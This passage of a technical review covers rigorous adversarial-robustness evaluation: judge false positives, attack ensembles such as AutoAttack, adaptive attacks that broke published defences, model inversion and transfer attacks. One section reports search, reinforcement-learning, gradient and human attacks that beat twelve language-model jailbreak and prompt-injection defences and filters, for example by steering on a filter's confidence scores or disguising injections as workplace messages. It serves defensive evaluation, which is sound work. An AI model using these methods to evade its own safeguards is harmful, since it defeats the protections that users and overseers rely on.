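For language models, a larger budget can also inflate the measured success rate, because the judge's false positives accumulate. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, and the judge wrongly flags a share f of its responses. If the mistakes are independent, the apparent success rate after N samples is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. With f at one in a thousand, it is 10% at 100 samples, 63% at 1,000 and almost 100% at 10,000. A model with a real weakness produces a curve of the same shape. False positives can also make immune requests look breakable, which hides the cases that the Beta method handles badly.

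The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest how large the effect is. The study reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, which would mean that nearly four in five of the automatic judge's flags were wrong. (The percentages printed next to these counts are the other way round, but the study's chart of the ratings also shows most responses at the harmless end.) To correct for these errors, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

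More optimisation steps can cause the same problem as more samples. One attack in the study, a variant of GCG, uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search, so it may end up producing text that the judge misclassifies. In the attacks whose progress the researchers tracked, human readers did not find the responses clearly more harmful as the search went on.

The study recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flags are correct, a single flagged response means a 30% chance that the attack worked. With five, the chance that at least one is correct rises to 83%, provided the judge's errors are independent. Multiplying by precision is a crude correction because it discounts a request with twenty flagged responses as heavily as a request with one.

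However, the errors are often not independent. On some requests, the four judges in the study agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so more flags or more judges would not have corrected the result. A tester who reports success at large N should therefore have people read a sample of the flagged responses from each attack and measure the judge's false positive rate on harmless responses from the same model.

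## Using different kinds of attack

More steps or samples won't help an attack that searches in the wrong direction. A tester can guard against this by running several attacks and counting every success, but only if the attacks fail for different reasons. If a saturated output gives PGD a zero gradient, a second attack that climbs the same loss will also get a zero gradient, so its failure adds no evidence of robustness.

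### Combining results input by input

Suppose a model classifies ten inputs correctly. Attack A breaks inputs 1 to 4 and attack B breaks inputs 3 to 6. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they break six inputs and leave 40%. Averaging the two scores, or reporting the lower one, would still give 60%. The tester has to record the result for each input and count an input as robust only if every attack failed on it:

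$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a}\; r_{i,a}$$

where r is 1 if the model still classifies input i correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. This is the per-input worst case. It can't exceed the score under the best single attack, and how far it falls below that depends on the overlap. Two attacks that each break four of ten inputs may break anywhere from four to eight together. An attack with a poor overall score can therefore add more than a near copy of the best one.

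All the attacks must obey the same perturbation bound. Researchers sometimes also combine attacks that make different kinds of change, which tests the range of changes a model can tolerate. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine attack types and 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. A tester can't tell from such a result whether the search for any one kind of change worked properly.

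### Close variants of one attack

The evaluation of ensemble diversity, a defence that trains several networks to disagree, included the attacks BIM, PGD and MIM. All three step along the gradient of the loss. BIM starts from the original image, PGD starts from a random point nearby, and MIM adds momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous ones. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that if one of these attacks fails, the others probably will too.

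In this case, all three attacks took only ten small steps. The defence's reported robust accuracy was 30.4% at ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of a better-tuned gradient attack with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which reduced robust accuracy to 0.18%. A gradient-free attack reduced it only to 88.55%, so adding one to the original evaluation would not have exposed the problem. The three original attacks had all taken too few steps, and the remedy was a longer search.

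### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to give testers a varied set of attacks with no settings to tune. It runs four attacks and reports the worst result for each input.

The first is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and Croce and Hein found that its loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so a high step count is poor evidence of a strong attack. Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size didn't change at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. The long first stage explores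 the permitted region, and the later stages refine the result.

The second attack is Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, which divides a difference between logits by another difference to cancel their scale. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn, using

$$L_{\text{target}}=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}$$

where z_t is the logit of the target class, z_y that of the true class, and the numbers in brackets rank the logits from largest to smallest. The untargeted denominator, z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, would cause trouble here. If the true class ranked first and the target third, the fraction would always be −1, so the attack would have no gradient to follow.

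FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat near the current image, and moves the image towards that boundary. The attack succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within ε.

The fourth, Square, doesn't use gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if the model's scores move toward a misclassification. AutoAttack gives it 5,000 queries per image.

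### Results on published models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, taken from recent defence papers. Measured robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one model, by more than ten points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a published attack that had used 180 restarts of 200 steps.

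This table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of some of the CIFAR-10 models. The bound is 0.031 for k-Winners-Take-All, which sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero, and 8/255 for the other models.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
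| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On standard adversarial training, combining the attacks gained only a quarter of a point over the best single attack. On the other models, at least one attack failed badly where another succeeded. FAB didn't fool k-Winners-Take-All on a single image, leaving its accuracy at 79.28%, the same as without any attack. Square was the strongest attack on that model, but the other attacks broke about 2% of images that Square missed.

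On all 49 models, the targeted DLR attack came within 12 points of the best attack. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. The targeted DLR attack is therefore the best choice for a tester who can run only one of the four, at least on colour photographs. On handwritten digits, Square matched or beat the others on all nine models.

AutoAttack needs changes for defences that behave randomly. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that they often fail on a new random draw. On each of nine such models, this version gave a lower accuracy than the published figure, and for seven of them the difference was more than ten percentage points.

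### Gradient-free search

SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, is another gradient-free method. Uesato and colleagues used it in their attack on PixelDefend. While Square tries changes and keeps the useful ones, SPSA estimates a gradient from the model's outputs and then climbs it as PGD would. For each estimate it draws k random lists v of plus and minus ones, with one entry per pixel value, and computes

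$$\hat g=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{L(x+c\,v_j)-L(x-c\,v_j)}{2c}\;v_j$$

where c is a small distance. Suppose an image has two pixels and the true gradient is (3, 1). The draw v = (1, 1) gives an estimate of (4, 4), and v = (1, −1) gives (2, −2). Both are wrong, but their average is (3, 1). A real image has thousands of pixel values, so the estimate needs many draws and stays noisy. Each draw requires two runs of the model.

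The two runs use inputs 2c apart, so SPSA can detect a slope that the exact gradient misses. If a defence rounds its input to fine steps, the derivative is zero almost everywhere, but the outputs at the two points can still differ. SPSA and Square both fail when the scores themselves don't change. An attack that uses only the final label avoids this problem, and Tramèr and colleagues note that such attacks can match gradient attacks if they run for long enough.

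A gradient-free attack can still fail for the same reason as PGD. SPSA also estimates the slope of a loss, so the imbalanced gradients of the adversarial interpolation defence can mislead both attacks. SPSA did barely better than PGD on this defence in Gomes's tests, and Square also did poorly in Croce and Hein's. Targeting each wrong class in turn was far more effective, so changing the loss helped much more on this model than searching without gradients.

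### Warnings and the RobustBench ranking

The AutoAttack software warns the user that its results may be unreliable if the model's output is random, the model returns probabilities instead of logits, gradients are zero, or the model runs an optimisation of its own at test time. It also warns if Square breaks images that the gradient-based attacks missed. That warning fits k-Winners-Take-All well, but it would probably also appear for many digit classifiers with good adversarial training, so it is a reason to investigate further rather than proof that a model masks gradients.

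RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a leaderboard of more than 120 models that lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has achieved. Another column marks models whose AutoAttack result may be unreliable. The ranking also excludes some designs on which standard attacks tend to fail, such as models with random outputs or zero gradients. A place on RobustBench is therefore better evidence of robustness for an ordinary network than an AutoAttack score is for an unusual defence that RobustBench would exclude.

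Croce and Hein describe their AutoAttack as a minimum test. An attack designed for "ensemble everything everywhere" reduced that defence's accuracy far below its accuracy under AutoAttack. On k-Winners-Take-All, giving the Square attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts lowered the defence's accuracy under Square from 20.44% to 8.0%, measured on 500 images.

### Attacks designed for each defence

Tramèr and colleagues selected 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and broke all of them. Almost all the defences' designers had tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused one that broke an earlier defence, without considering whether it suited the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were usually simpler than the original ones. But each attack depended on finding out what was stopping the search for adversarial examples, and no single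 strategy would have worked on all 13.

**k-Winners-Take-All.** A plot showed the loss jumping even very close to an image, so the researchers averaged gradients at 20,000 random points around the image for each step of the attack. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the defence to 0.16%, when the defence's designers had claimed 50.0%. AutoAttack's 18.50% comes from a different network, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The defence had made adversarial training less effective, since the same kind of training without it normally leaves accuracy under attack well over 40%.

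The Max-Mahalanobis loss defence assigns each class a fixed point and labels an image by the nearest point. Its largest logit was near 0 and the rest were near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant, which had worked on defensive distillation, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Minimising the distance to each wrong class's point lowered accuracy to less than 0.5%. AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, would have been enough here, because its targeted attack also reduced accuracy to zero.

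The error-correcting codes defence combines many networks, each trained to answer a different yes-or-no question about the image. Its implementation applied exponentials and logarithms one after another, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary functions and attacking the logits reduced accuracy from a claimed 57% to below 20%. Targeting every wrong class, restarting five times and keeping any successful adversarial example found along the way reduced accuracy further, to below 5%.

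One generative classifier combines three networks and four scores, adds randomness and then runs a detector. The researchers first tried random noise with thousands of restarts, and accuracy on digits fell below 50%. It fell because the classifier was so variable that it mislabelled even an unchanged digit 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by resubmitting the same image. The researchers then looked for perturbations that worked more reliably. They found that only one of the four scores differed much between classes, and attacking that score reduced accuracy below 5%. On CIFAR-10, an attack that imitated the internal features of an image from another class fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

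One defence uses a sparse Fourier transform to compress and reconstruct the image, with the aim of resisting attacks that change only a few pixels. Its designers tested it by attacking the classifier alone and then applying the defence to the altered images. When Tramèr and colleagues included the compression step in the attack, they could fool the defended classifier by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for a classifier with no defence.

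These cases show that a long list of failed attacks isn't enough to prove a defence is robust. Ten attacks on the classifier alone would all have missed the Fourier defence's weakness, because none would have accounted for the compression. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that testers can't automate adaptive attacks, and they recommend starting with a simple one and adding complexity only when it fails. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still finds no defence that satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness to the range of attacks on deployed systems.

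### Defences against training-data reconstruction

The same mistake has occurred in privacy research. In a model inversion attack, an attacker with full access to a face classifier tries to reconstruct what a person in its training data looks like. The attacker adjusts the input to an image generator until the classifier confidently recognises the generated face as that person. The attack's success rate is the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier assigns to that person.

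Researchers usually test defences with one attack, PPA, at its published settings. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, kept the generator and target models the same but made two changes to the search. They raised the learning rate, which controls the step size, tenfold, and replaced the loss with one of two versions of cross-entropy. One of these uses negative label smoothing:

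$$L=-\sum_{j=1}^{C} q_j\log p_j,\qquad q_c = 1.05-\frac{0.05}{C},\quad q_j=-\frac{0.05}{C}\ \text{ for } j\neq c$$

where c is the chosen person, C is the number of people and p_j is the classifier's probability for person j. The gradient with respect to the logit of c is p_c − q_c. With ordinary cross-entropy q_c is 1, so the gradient disappears as the classifier becomes certain. Here it approaches about −0.05, so the search can continue. PPA's standard loss was also meant to prevent vanishing gradients, but a loss that solves this problem on one model may search badly on another.

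The figures below are for a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. The last column gives the highest rate among the standard attack and the two modified attacks.

| Model | Success, standard attack | Success, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| MixUp, a common training technique | 48.8% | 90.6% |

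In its original evaluation, NegLS seemed to prevent almost nine in ten reconstructions. Part of the increase in the success rate comes from a better attack, since it also rose against the undefended model. The gap between NegLS and no defence shrank from 72 percentage points to 28, so the defence still had some effect in this test. For Trap-MID, the gap shrank from 42 points to 10. The improvement also varied between datasets. On CelebA, another set of celebrity faces, the success rate against NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

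Smith and colleagues call their attacks adaptive, but they applied the same changes to every model, so an attack built for one defence might recover more. Combining the three attacks for each person could also raise the rates, because the table reports only the best overall rate.

An attack's measured success also depends on which classifier scores the reconstructions. For one adversarially trained model, the usual scoring classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while an adversarially trained classifier recognised 90.1% of the same images. For the undefended model, switching to the adversarially trained classifier lowered the rate from 82.3% to 46.3%. Testers who use several attacks therefore still need to check how they measure success.

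### Twelve language-model defences

Most evaluations of language-model defences in 2025 either replayed a fixed list of known attack prompts or ran a general-purpose attack with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with attacks chosen and adjusted for each. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

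The attacks came from four families. The gradient attack was GCG. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training wrote a prompt, received the target's response and a score, and tried again, for up to five rounds. Training then changed the attacker's parameters to make high-scoring prompts more likely. The search attack kept a pool of prompts, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite some of them, and used another model to rate the results from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no rating would not have measured partial progress. The human attacks came from a contest with $20,000 in prizes, which more than 500 people entered.

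| Defence | What it does | Automated attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special symbols | Search | 95% or more |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95% or more |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Diverts the model's activity when harmful text begins | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
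| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions inside data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Search | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether an input disrupts a secret dummy task | Reinforcement learning | Above 80% |
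| MELON | Reruns an agent with another request and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted for the user's. MELON relied on the attacker not knowing about the second run. The search reached 76% without that knowledge and 95% with a description of the defence, by finding prompts that took effect only in the real run.

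The four filters differ in training data and size, but the search could use each filter's confidence score to improve its prompts. Many successful prompts looked like ordinary workplace messages, which a filter can't block without also blocking harmless text. PIGuard was the hardest filter to evade, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% without a defence to 39%.

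Nasr and colleagues didn't test any defence against all four families of attack. They picked the attacks they thought most likely to work, and used the gradient attack only on RPO. The study therefore shows that each defence failed against at least one attack, but its results can't be used to rank the families. Leaving out gradients may have made little difference on text. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) found that a basic random search succeeded about as often as GCG on Llama 2 with the same amount of computation.

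The results also depended on the underlying model. The next table compares a fixed attack template with the adapted search on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads untrusted text while using tools.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
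| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked even with no defence, so its failure against a defence isn't evidence that the defence works. The search did much better but still failed often. Nasr and colleagues believe, but didn't test, that a larger budget would make it succeed more often. This is plausible because they ran it only once per scenario and individual runs vary a lot. They also left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Their attack is certain to fail against such a defence in most of the scenarios they used, though these defences suit fewer tasks.

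Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers can learn to exploit the scoring. On StruQ, for example, the attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times. This made the target more likely to echo the phrase, which raised the score without properly testing the defence.

### People and automated search

The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, while the contest's participants succeeded in all 29. This supports adding human testers to an evaluation.

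However, the comparison exaggerates the advantage of any one person. A scenario counted as broken if a single participant succeeded, so the 100% reflects the best attempt among as many as several hundred people with different ideas and starting points, while the search had one attempt. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. Much of the participants' advantage therefore came from their number and variety, and repeating the search from different starting points might close some of the gap.

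### Automated attackers that lose variety

Training an attacker can reduce the variety that makes extra attempts useful. Reinforcement learning usually gives every successful attack the same reward, whether its trick is familiar or new. If three of 16 attempts succeed with one trick, one succeeds with another and the other 12 fail, the more common trick receives three times as much reinforcement in total.

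Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this in three runs that trained an attacker and a defender against each other. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. An embedding model turned every attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content were close together. Tava then compared the average distance between attacks on the same request with that of the untrained attacker:

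$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

where d_b(u) is the average distance for request b after u updates. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as varied as at the start.

| Run | ADR after 24 updates | First-try success, untrained | First-try success, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0% | 77% |

The loss of variety was not steady, as ADR first rose well above 1 in two runs. The mix of tricks also changed. Presenting a request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from about 14% of successes early in training to 63% near the end. By the last update, this approach made up 79% of successes in the first run but only 32% in the third, so combining attackers from separate runs may restore some variety.

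Part of the fall in ADR may come from the measurement. The attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to have closer embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final values were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also ended training early, partly for budget reasons, after intermediate results already suggested a loss of variety. Tava did not run a comparison with a fixed defender, so the experiment can't show whether training the two models together caused this loss.

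The final attackers succeeded on all 26 requests within eight tries, so the success rate did not reveal the problem. A tester who reports 10,000 prompts from such an attacker may have tested many versions of a few ideas. If a defence blocks the trick the attacker relies on, most of its attempts will fail. Developers can reward the attacker for attacks that differ from earlier ones, or keep the best example of each type, as Nasr and colleagues' search did for prompts of different lengths and content.

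AI agents can also write new search methods, as in *Claudini*. An agent can change an attack's code, run it, and keep the changes that improve the result, automating some of the work of attack design. But a hundred programs derived from the same code and optimizing the same loss may all fail on the same defence. Before claiming that a new program adds diversity, a tester should run it and the existing attacks under the same limits and count the inputs on which only the new program succeeds.

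## Trying the attack on related models

When a model's gradients point every attack that uses them in the wrong direction, a tester can create adversarial examples on a different model and try them on the target. Attackers use this method, called transfer, because they can't see inside the target, but a tester who has full access can also use it to check the direct attack.

The tester picks a related model as a surrogate, runs an ordinary white-box attack on it and feeds the resulting adversarial inputs to the target unchanged. The target without its defence is a natural surrogate, but the tester can also use a separately trained network, an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the parameters saved during training) or a sibling model from the same developer. The perturbation bound must be the same as in the direct attack. The attack must also work on the surrogate itself, because otherwise its failure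 on the target is uninformative.

If the direct attack fails on an image but a transferred one succeeds within the same bound, the direct attack missed an adversarial example because of gradient masking, a bug or too few steps. Its failure was therefore not evidence of robustness.

### How single-step training distorts gradients

The best-known case is in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017). Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had earlier trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet photographs altered by a single-step attack, because running many steps for every training image took too much computation. The network resisted single-step attacks but not iterative ones. Because iterative attacks didn't transfer reliably between models, the three researchers concluded that the network would also resist attackers without access to it.

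Training on FGSM images, the simplest version of this method, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; y\big)\Big]$$

The parameters θ appear both in the loss and in the gradient that creates the altered image. Training can therefore reduce the loss either by making the network robust or by reshaping the loss near each training image so that the gradient there leads to a harmless perturbation.

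For an input with a single value, the loss might be 3.0 at the right-hand end of the permitted range and 0.2 at the left-hand end. If the loss slopes gently down to the right at the starting point, FGSM steps to the left-hand end, where the loss is only 0.2. The adversarial example on the right still exists, but training never uses it.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the Inception v3 network and a larger one, Inception ResNet v2, that they had trained the same way. The bound was 16/256, and the single-step attack targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The error rates in the table include images the networks misclassify without any attack.

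| Network | No attack | Direct single step | Best single step from another network | Direct, random step first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% |

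On the ordinary networks, the direct attack did better than the transferred one, as expected. On the adversarially trained networks, the transferred attack did better. The direct attack raised the error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 by less than five percentage points, while examples transferred from a different network raised it by 14.

The attack in the last column takes a random step of half the perturbation bound before computing its one gradient. This moves the image out of the small region where the loss is curved. On the trained Inception v3, it beat even an attack that took two gradient steps, which reached 58.3%, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. It also did far better than the transferred attack, which had exposed the masking but greatly understated how weak the network was.

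The defended network's gradients pointed the wrong way, but a check for vanishing gradients would have missed this because the gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10). A single step on the defended network reached 7% of the loss that an iterative attack found, compared with 19% on the ordinary one. A defended network can also be a poor surrogate for attacking related models. Single-step examples prepared on this one gave an undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, against 39.2% for examples from the ordinary Inception v3.

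Adding the random step to training didn't solve the problem. A digit classifier trained that way was over 90% accurate against the attack it had trained on, but only 18% accurate against 20 steps of PGD. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) adds penalties to the training loss to reduce the masking, while keeping the low compute of a single step. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) argues that multi-step training has the same flaw. But for standard adversarial training under its usual ℓ∞ bound, accuracy under AutoAttack was within three points of the published figure, so any such effect must have been small, or all four of AutoAttack's attacks failed to expose it.

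### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

A tester who has no related model can train one on the target's answers, as Papernot and colleagues did to attack hosted classifiers. Their method needs only a small set of images to begin with. After training a first surrogate F on the target's labels for these, the tester creates a new image from each:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x F_{c}(x)$$

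where c is the label the target gave x, F_c is the surrogate's output for that label, and λ is a step size, 0.1 in the main experiments. The step moves the image in a direction in which the surrogate's answer changes quickly, so the target's label for the new image is informative about where the boundary between classes lies. The target labels the new images, and the tester retrains the surrogate on the enlarged set. Querying the target with random noise instead didn't produce a usable surrogate.

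The surrogate doesn't need to be very accurate. In one run against MetaMind's hosted digit classifier, the researchers began with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the surrogate labelled only 67% of test digits correctly, but 78.7% of the adversarial examples made using it fooled the target. The perturbations were large, at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This method suits masked models because the surrogate is trained only on the target's labels. If a defence spoils the target's gradients but leaves its decisions mostly unchanged, training on those decisions doesn't push the surrogate to reproduce the spoiled gradients.

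The choice of surrogate still affects the result. Papernot and colleagues tried nine surrogate architectures against one digit classifier with perturbations of 0.4, and between 43% and 76% of the adversarial examples transferred, depending on the architecture. They considered the effect of architecture limited, but a tester who picked the worst of the nine would have missed many of the target's errors.

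### What makes an example transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what transfer depends on when the loss is roughly linear near the input. For a perturbation of ℓ₂ length ε along the surrogate's gradient ∇L̂, the target's loss rises by

$$\Delta L \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla \hat L\cdot\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla \hat L\rVert_2} \;=\; \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert_2\cos\varphi$$

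where ∇L is the target's gradient and φ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack would raise the loss by ε‖∇L‖₂, so cos φ is the share of the direct attack's effect that survives the transfer. If the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4) and the target's is (4, 3), the share is 24/25, or 96%. If the target's gradient is (4, −3), the share is zero, even though each model is equally easy to attack directly.

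In their experiments with digits and Android malware, attacks transferred better between models whose gradients were better aligned. A tester can measure this alignment without running an attack, but the measurement isn't reliable when the target's gradients may be masked. The formula assumes that the target's gradient describes its loss, which was false for the trained Inception v3. For such a model, a low cosine similarity between the gradients could mean that the models differ or that the target's gradient is wrong.

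Simpler surrogates also tended to work better. Demontis and colleagues compared versions of several classifiers with strong and weak regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The loss of a weakly regularised model is irregular, so an attack can settle in a dip or peak that exists only in that model. The strongly regularised models, whose loss is smoother, gave examples that worked on more targets, even with a fifth of the training data.

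An adversarial example is also more likely to transfer if the surrogate misclassifies it with high confidence. An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary. The target's boundary is usually in a slightly different place, so the target may still classify the image correctly. Testers should therefore let the attack use the whole perturbation bound and push the surrogate towards a confident mistake.

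Taking more attack steps on the surrogate doesn't always improve transfer. Tramèr and colleagues found that FGSM transferred better than iterative attacks to their ImageNet networks, and that starting with a random step made transfer worse. Preparing examples with several attacks is therefore safer.

Transferred attacks can fool models that have no gradient, such as random forests. A forest combines many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Demontis and colleagues used small perturbations prepared on other models to fool forests that distinguish 8s from 9s. One tree tested whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much harder to fool on the malware data, where an attack could change only a few features.

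### Reading the four outcomes

Combining the direct and transferred results gives four cases:

| Direct attack | Transferred attack | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The model is vulnerable. Inputs that only the transferred attack breaks may still reveal partial masking. |
| Succeeds | Fails | The model is vulnerable, and the surrogate was a poor guide to it. Partial masking remains possible. |
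| Fails | Succeeds | The model is vulnerable and the direct search was broken, by masking or by some other fault. |
| Fails | Fails | Very little. The model may be robust, or its gradients may be masked and the surrogate unsuitable. |

It is easy to read too much into a failed transfer. Papernot and colleagues did so with the digit classifier they had trained on FGSM images at a bound of 0.3. Direct and transferred attacks at that bound both nearly always failed, and they concluded that training on large perturbations prevents the black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues later trained five digit classifiers on FGSM images at the same bound, and prepared their transferred attacks on networks trained with the real data:

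| Digit classifier | Direct FGSM | Direct FGSM, random step first | Best transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| B | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B without input dropout | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| D | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

Four of the five networks showed signs of masking. The exception, B, was trained on images with parts randomly hidden, which probably gave it more varied perturbations to learn from. These networks differ from Papernot's, so the results don't prove that his was masked. But they make masking a real possibility, which neither of his two attacks could have ruled out.

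A defence can also resist transferred attacks without being robust to direct ones, so testing it only with transferred attacks can make it look far too strong. Ensemble adversarial training, the remedy that Tramèr and colleagues proposed, trains a network partly on adversarial examples from other, fixed networks. The network being trained can't weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients. An Inception v3 trained this way with two other networks had an error rate of 23.6% without an attack and 34.0% under the strongest of 20 transferred attacks. But the direct attack with a random first step was about as effective against it as against the earlier network, which had an error rate of 64.8% under that attack.

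*Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) notes that many researchers had used Papernot's attack to show that their defences were robust in a black-box setting. But the attack may fail just because the surrogate is a poor copy of the defended model.

### Inert transfer as evidence against masking

*Fluently Lying*, the April 2026 paper on attacks against object detection, instead treats failed transfer as inconsistent with gradient masking. Its main target is EMS-YOLO, a spiking network that finds objects in photographs. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced the network's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.528 to 0.042, though it still reported 71% as many objects as before. Attacks prepared on other models were "inert". According to the paper, masking typically makes transferred attacks stronger than direct ones, and the opposite happened here.

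This is the second case in the outcome table. The direct attack's success shows that the gradients were somewhat useful. The failed transfer adds almost nothing, because a successful transfer would have been evidence of masking but a failed one is only weak evidence against it. A separately trained copy of EMS-YOLO would have been a more demanding test.

The measure used to call the transfer inert is also unsuitable, because it subtracts the percentage fall in the number of detections from the percentage fall in accuracy and so doesn't show how large either fall was. The paper reports a value of −13 or lower for attacks transferred to EMS-YOLO. Falls of 20% in accuracy and 33% in detections would give −13, and so would falls of 80% and 93%. Unless the attacks improved accuracy, they must have removed at least 13% of the detections. For attacks transferred from EMS-YOLO to other models, the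 value was about zero, which could mean no damage or severe and equal falls in both.

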